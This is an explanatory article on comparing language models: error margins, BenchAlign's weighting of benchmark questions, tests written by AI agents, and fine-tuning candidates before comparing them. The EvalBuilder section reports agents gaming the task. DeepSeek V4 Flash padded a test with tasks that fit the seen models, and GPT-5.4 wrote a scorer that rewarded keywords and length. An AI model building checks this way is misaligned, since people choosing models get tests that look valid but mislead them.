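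Writing good questions is often the expensive part of testing, so it can help to have each model answer every question several times and average the results. Averaging reduces the noise from variation in a model's answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from varying answers. The choice of questions would then account for at most a fifth of the variance, or 0.04 of a total of 0.20. Five answers to each of 200 questions reduce the total to 0.04 + 0.16/5 = 0.072, and the margin to 3.7 points. A single answer to each of 1,000 questions takes the same amount of computing and reduces the margin to 2.8 points, but requires writing 800 more questions.

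Several questions about the same story give less information about a model's accuracy than the same number of questions about different stories, because a model that misreads the story may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

When comparing two candidates, an expert needs to mark only the questions on which their short answers differ, because identical answers can't change the difference between their scores. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) describes a way to choose the questions that should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) describes a similar approach for questions that arrive one at a time, with more than 130 models. But its method ranks the models by how closely their text resembles a reference answer, which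 is a poor measure of reasoning. The margins above assume randomly chosen questions, so they don't apply directly to questions picked by either paper's method.

### BenchAlign: reweighting a benchmark's questions

Some questions in a general benchmark may predict a particular task much better than others. BenchAlign, a method from Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, gives each question its own weight. Model i's score is

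s_i = Σ w_m x_im

where x_im is the model's result on question m and w_m is the question's weight. The method starts from a trusted ranking of some models and finds the weights that minimise

Σ log(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

over all pairs in which the trusted ranking puts model i above model j. A pair in the wrong order adds a lot to this sum, and a pair in the right order with a wide gap adds almost nothing.

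Gutierrez and colleagues used 4,364 open-weight models and 21,065 questions from five of the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks. To get target rankings, they scored each model's replies to the sixth benchmark, IFEval, for helpfulness or honesty, using reward models trained to predict ratings of answers. They then fitted the weights on smaller models and tried to rank larger ones. The table gives Spearman's ρ with the target ranking for models of 70 billion parameters or more, none of which they used in fitting.

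| Target (reward model) | Equal weights | Best single task of 52 | BenchAlign | Pairs BenchAlign put in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 78% |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 62% |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 77% |
| Honesty (DPA) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 75% |

BenchAlign clearly beat the plain average on all four targets, but on the GPT2 target it was no better than the best single task. For each target, the best single task also predicted results much better than the plain average did. Someone drawing up a shortlist may therefore do better with the most relevant column of a leaderboard than with its overall score.

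The main obstacle to using BenchAlign is the amount of data it needs. It fits one number for every question, whereas methods that predict a task from a few factors fit only a handful. It needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well, though existing methods for shortening benchmarks cut the questions to 1,500 with no loss of accuracy. Groups of as few as 20 models were sometimes enough, but Gutierrez and colleagues found these by trying many groups and checking the results. They could not identify good groups in advance from the models' families and generations.

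None of the targets was reasoning accuracy, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a task such as deduction. Gutierrez and colleagues also found that the benchmark must already correlate positively with the target. Anyone who had ranked hundreds of models on their own task would have little need for a substitute, unless they had to screen new models regularly. Even then, models from a new family could be harder to rank than the larger models in this experiment, many of which had smaller relatives among the models used for fitting.

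### EvalBuilder: tests written by AI agents

In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI agents could write a small test that ranks models in the same order as an expensive one. The expensive reference tests were SWE-bench Verified, with 500 real software problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89 command-line tasks. Each agent received the reference scores of seven models, both open-weight and closed, and records of the models' work. It had up to 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks and a scoring program, try them on the seven models, and revise them where the ranking was wrong.

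The researchers then collected new answers from these seven models and from three that the agent had not seen: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6. The percentages below are the share of model pairs ranked correctly, counting only pairs with at least one unseen model. Spearman's ρ covers all ten models.

| Agent that wrote the test | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
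| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% (ρ = 0.47) | 68% (ρ = 0.59) |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% (ρ = −0.06) | 68% (ρ = 0.29) |
| GLM-5.2 | 58% (ρ = 0.04) | 59% (ρ = 0.19) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58% (ρ = 0.30) | 14% (ρ = −0.19) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% (ρ = −0.18) | 32% (ρ = 0.14) |

The ten percentages average 51%, about as good as tossing a coin. Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall, but each agent wrote only one test per reference, and 75% is only 18 of 24 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7's SWE-bench test gave all three unseen models the same score, so it could not have helped in choosing among them.

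Some of the agents fitted their tests too closely to the seven models they could see. DeepSeek V4 Flash found nine tasks that happened to reproduce the SWE-bench ranking and padded them with 31 on which all seven models scored the same. Its test put 90% of the pairs of these models in the right order during construction, but 55% when the same models gave fresh answers. GPT-5.4 wrote a scoring program that rewarded keywords and length, so it gave high scores to answers made of keywords, padding and a function that did nothing.

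Zhu and colleagues conclude that AI-generated tests are far from reliable substitutes for expensive ones. The method also needs scores from an expensive test to imitate, which someone with a new reasoning task rarely has. An AI model can still help draft questions if a person checks the answers and the scoring rule. Newer agents may do better, but anyone choosing a model should first check that a generated test correctly ranks some models that were not used to create it.

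### As released or after fine-tuning?

Someone who will run a model as downloaded should compare the candidates as released. Fine-tuning can change the ranking, so anyone who plans to fine-tune should first give every candidate the same fine-tuning and then compare them, a method called train-before-test. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 61 models for Natural Questions, only six of the original top ten stayed in the top ten.

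Fine-tuning can matter more than the choice between released models. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested models on sorting political events into nine categories. The weakest fine-tuned model got 72.9% right, compared with 65.9% for the best commercial model and 51.9% for the best open-weight model, both used as released. This task is classification rather than reasoning, but a researcher who tested only models as released would have wrongly concluded that the commercial model was the best option.

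Fine-tuning every candidate takes a lot of compute, and predicting which will do best is difficult. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, trained 50 variants of a model with 1 billion parameters and fine-tuned them for common-sense reasoning and two kinds of question answering. Choosing the model with the lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was wrong in more than 60% of pairs, worse than guessing. This is probably because some variants were trained to fill gaps in text instead of predicting the next word, which worsened their perplexity but helped them after fine-tuning. The best simple predictor, accuracy with a few worked examples in the prompt, was wrong in 23 to 30% of pairs, and a trained combination of predictors was wrong in about 25%. The combination was least reliable for close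 pairs, but it usually kept the best models in a small shortlist. A quick test with worked examples can therefore reduce ten candidates to three or four, but choosing among those still requires fine-tuning each one.

Each candidate model should be fine-tuned on the data that the final model will get, because the choice of data can change the scores considerably. For tasks without training data, Wang and Heckel's reinforcement learning method is an alternative. It starts from one solved question, and changing that question moved accuracy on MATH500 by less than a point. With ordinary fine-tuning, the training data should contain none of the test questions, or the comparison may reward memorisation.
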